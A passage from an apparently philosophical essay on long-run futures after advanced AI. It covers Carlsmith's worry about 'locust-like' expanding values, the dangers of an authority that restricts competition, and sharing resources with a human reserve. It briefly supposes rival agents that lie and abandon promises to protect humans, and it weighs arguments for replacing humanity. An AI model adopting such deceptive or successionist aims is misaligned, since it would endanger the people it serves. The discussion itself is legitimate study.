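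Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail against "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If the journey took a more careful traveller a billion years, the locust-like agent would arrive about ten million years earlier and could consume the second galaxy before the other traveller got there. Others could not bargain with it, because it does not want to save anything for later.

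Less extreme rivals could have an advantage too. They might lie when good agents would not, or act while good agents were still thinking. They would also have no fragile humans to look after, so keeping the promise that protects us would be a handicap. A similar disadvantage could appear well before anyone reaches another galaxy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it for firms that keep people in charge of decisions.

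The usual remedy is to restrict competition. A government or other authority could forbid anyone to create locust-like agents. It could also limit reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power. Carlsmith finds these measures scary and compares them to Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce them might become totalitarian or end discovery. It might also fail, because rivalry could start again inside it and its members might come to love power for its own sake. If locusts had already evolved on a distant planet, a civilisation that held itself back might lose to them, though Carlsmith guesses that nobody is close enough to meet.

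Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would need to restrict locust-like values a good deal. A commenter on his talk is less worried, and thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space warfare favours defenders. If it does, locusts could not easily take what others already held, and a small reserve might survive next to them. On the commenter's estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, but is surprised by how confident other people are about it.

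A world of locusts might not be worthless either. They would need great intelligence to build their spaceships, and if every mind that reflects on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Carlsmith is much less hopeful about kindness to the weak, which humans in a reserve would need.

The remedy also makes the promise to humans harder to trust. An authority that could stop every locust in the galaxy could take the Earth whenever it liked. Our safety would then depend on the goodwill of every generation of its leaders.

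### Where sharing helps most

Sharing is the best answer to the argument for replacing humanity entirely, the extreme form of succession. If the solar system is one part in ten trillion of the available resources, almost all of a better future is possible with us still here, and human survival is not the serious obstacle that the argument assumes. A successionist who would not leave us even that much needs a stronger reason than the wish for more good lives, since he would be ending a species for a tiny improvement. But sharing does not preserve humanity's leading role, and nobody has yet explained how to make an agreement to share last.

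Living in separate communities also works fairly well for people who want to change themselves. Those who want to live for a thousand years with a much stronger mind could do so, while others kept to a human lifespan among people who felt the same. There would be enough resources for both groups, but a marriage between a member of one and a member of the other might not last. Mr Bloggs could join the mechanizers only by leaving his wife among the humanizers. Under Bostrom's seven conditions, losing her and his old friends would also count against his remaining the same person. Visits and mixed towns would help only some couples.

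Sharing the gains from AI does least for people who rely on it without changing themselves. They may lose mainly skill, influence and the need for one another, and none of these becomes easier to keep when everyone is richer. A town could preserve them by keeping AI out of its hospital, so that its doctors were still needed. Sooner or later, a child there would have an illness that only AI could cure. If the town sent her away for treatment, as it surely should, its doctors would still matter for broken arms and fevers, but parents would know to go elsewhere when a child's life was at stake.
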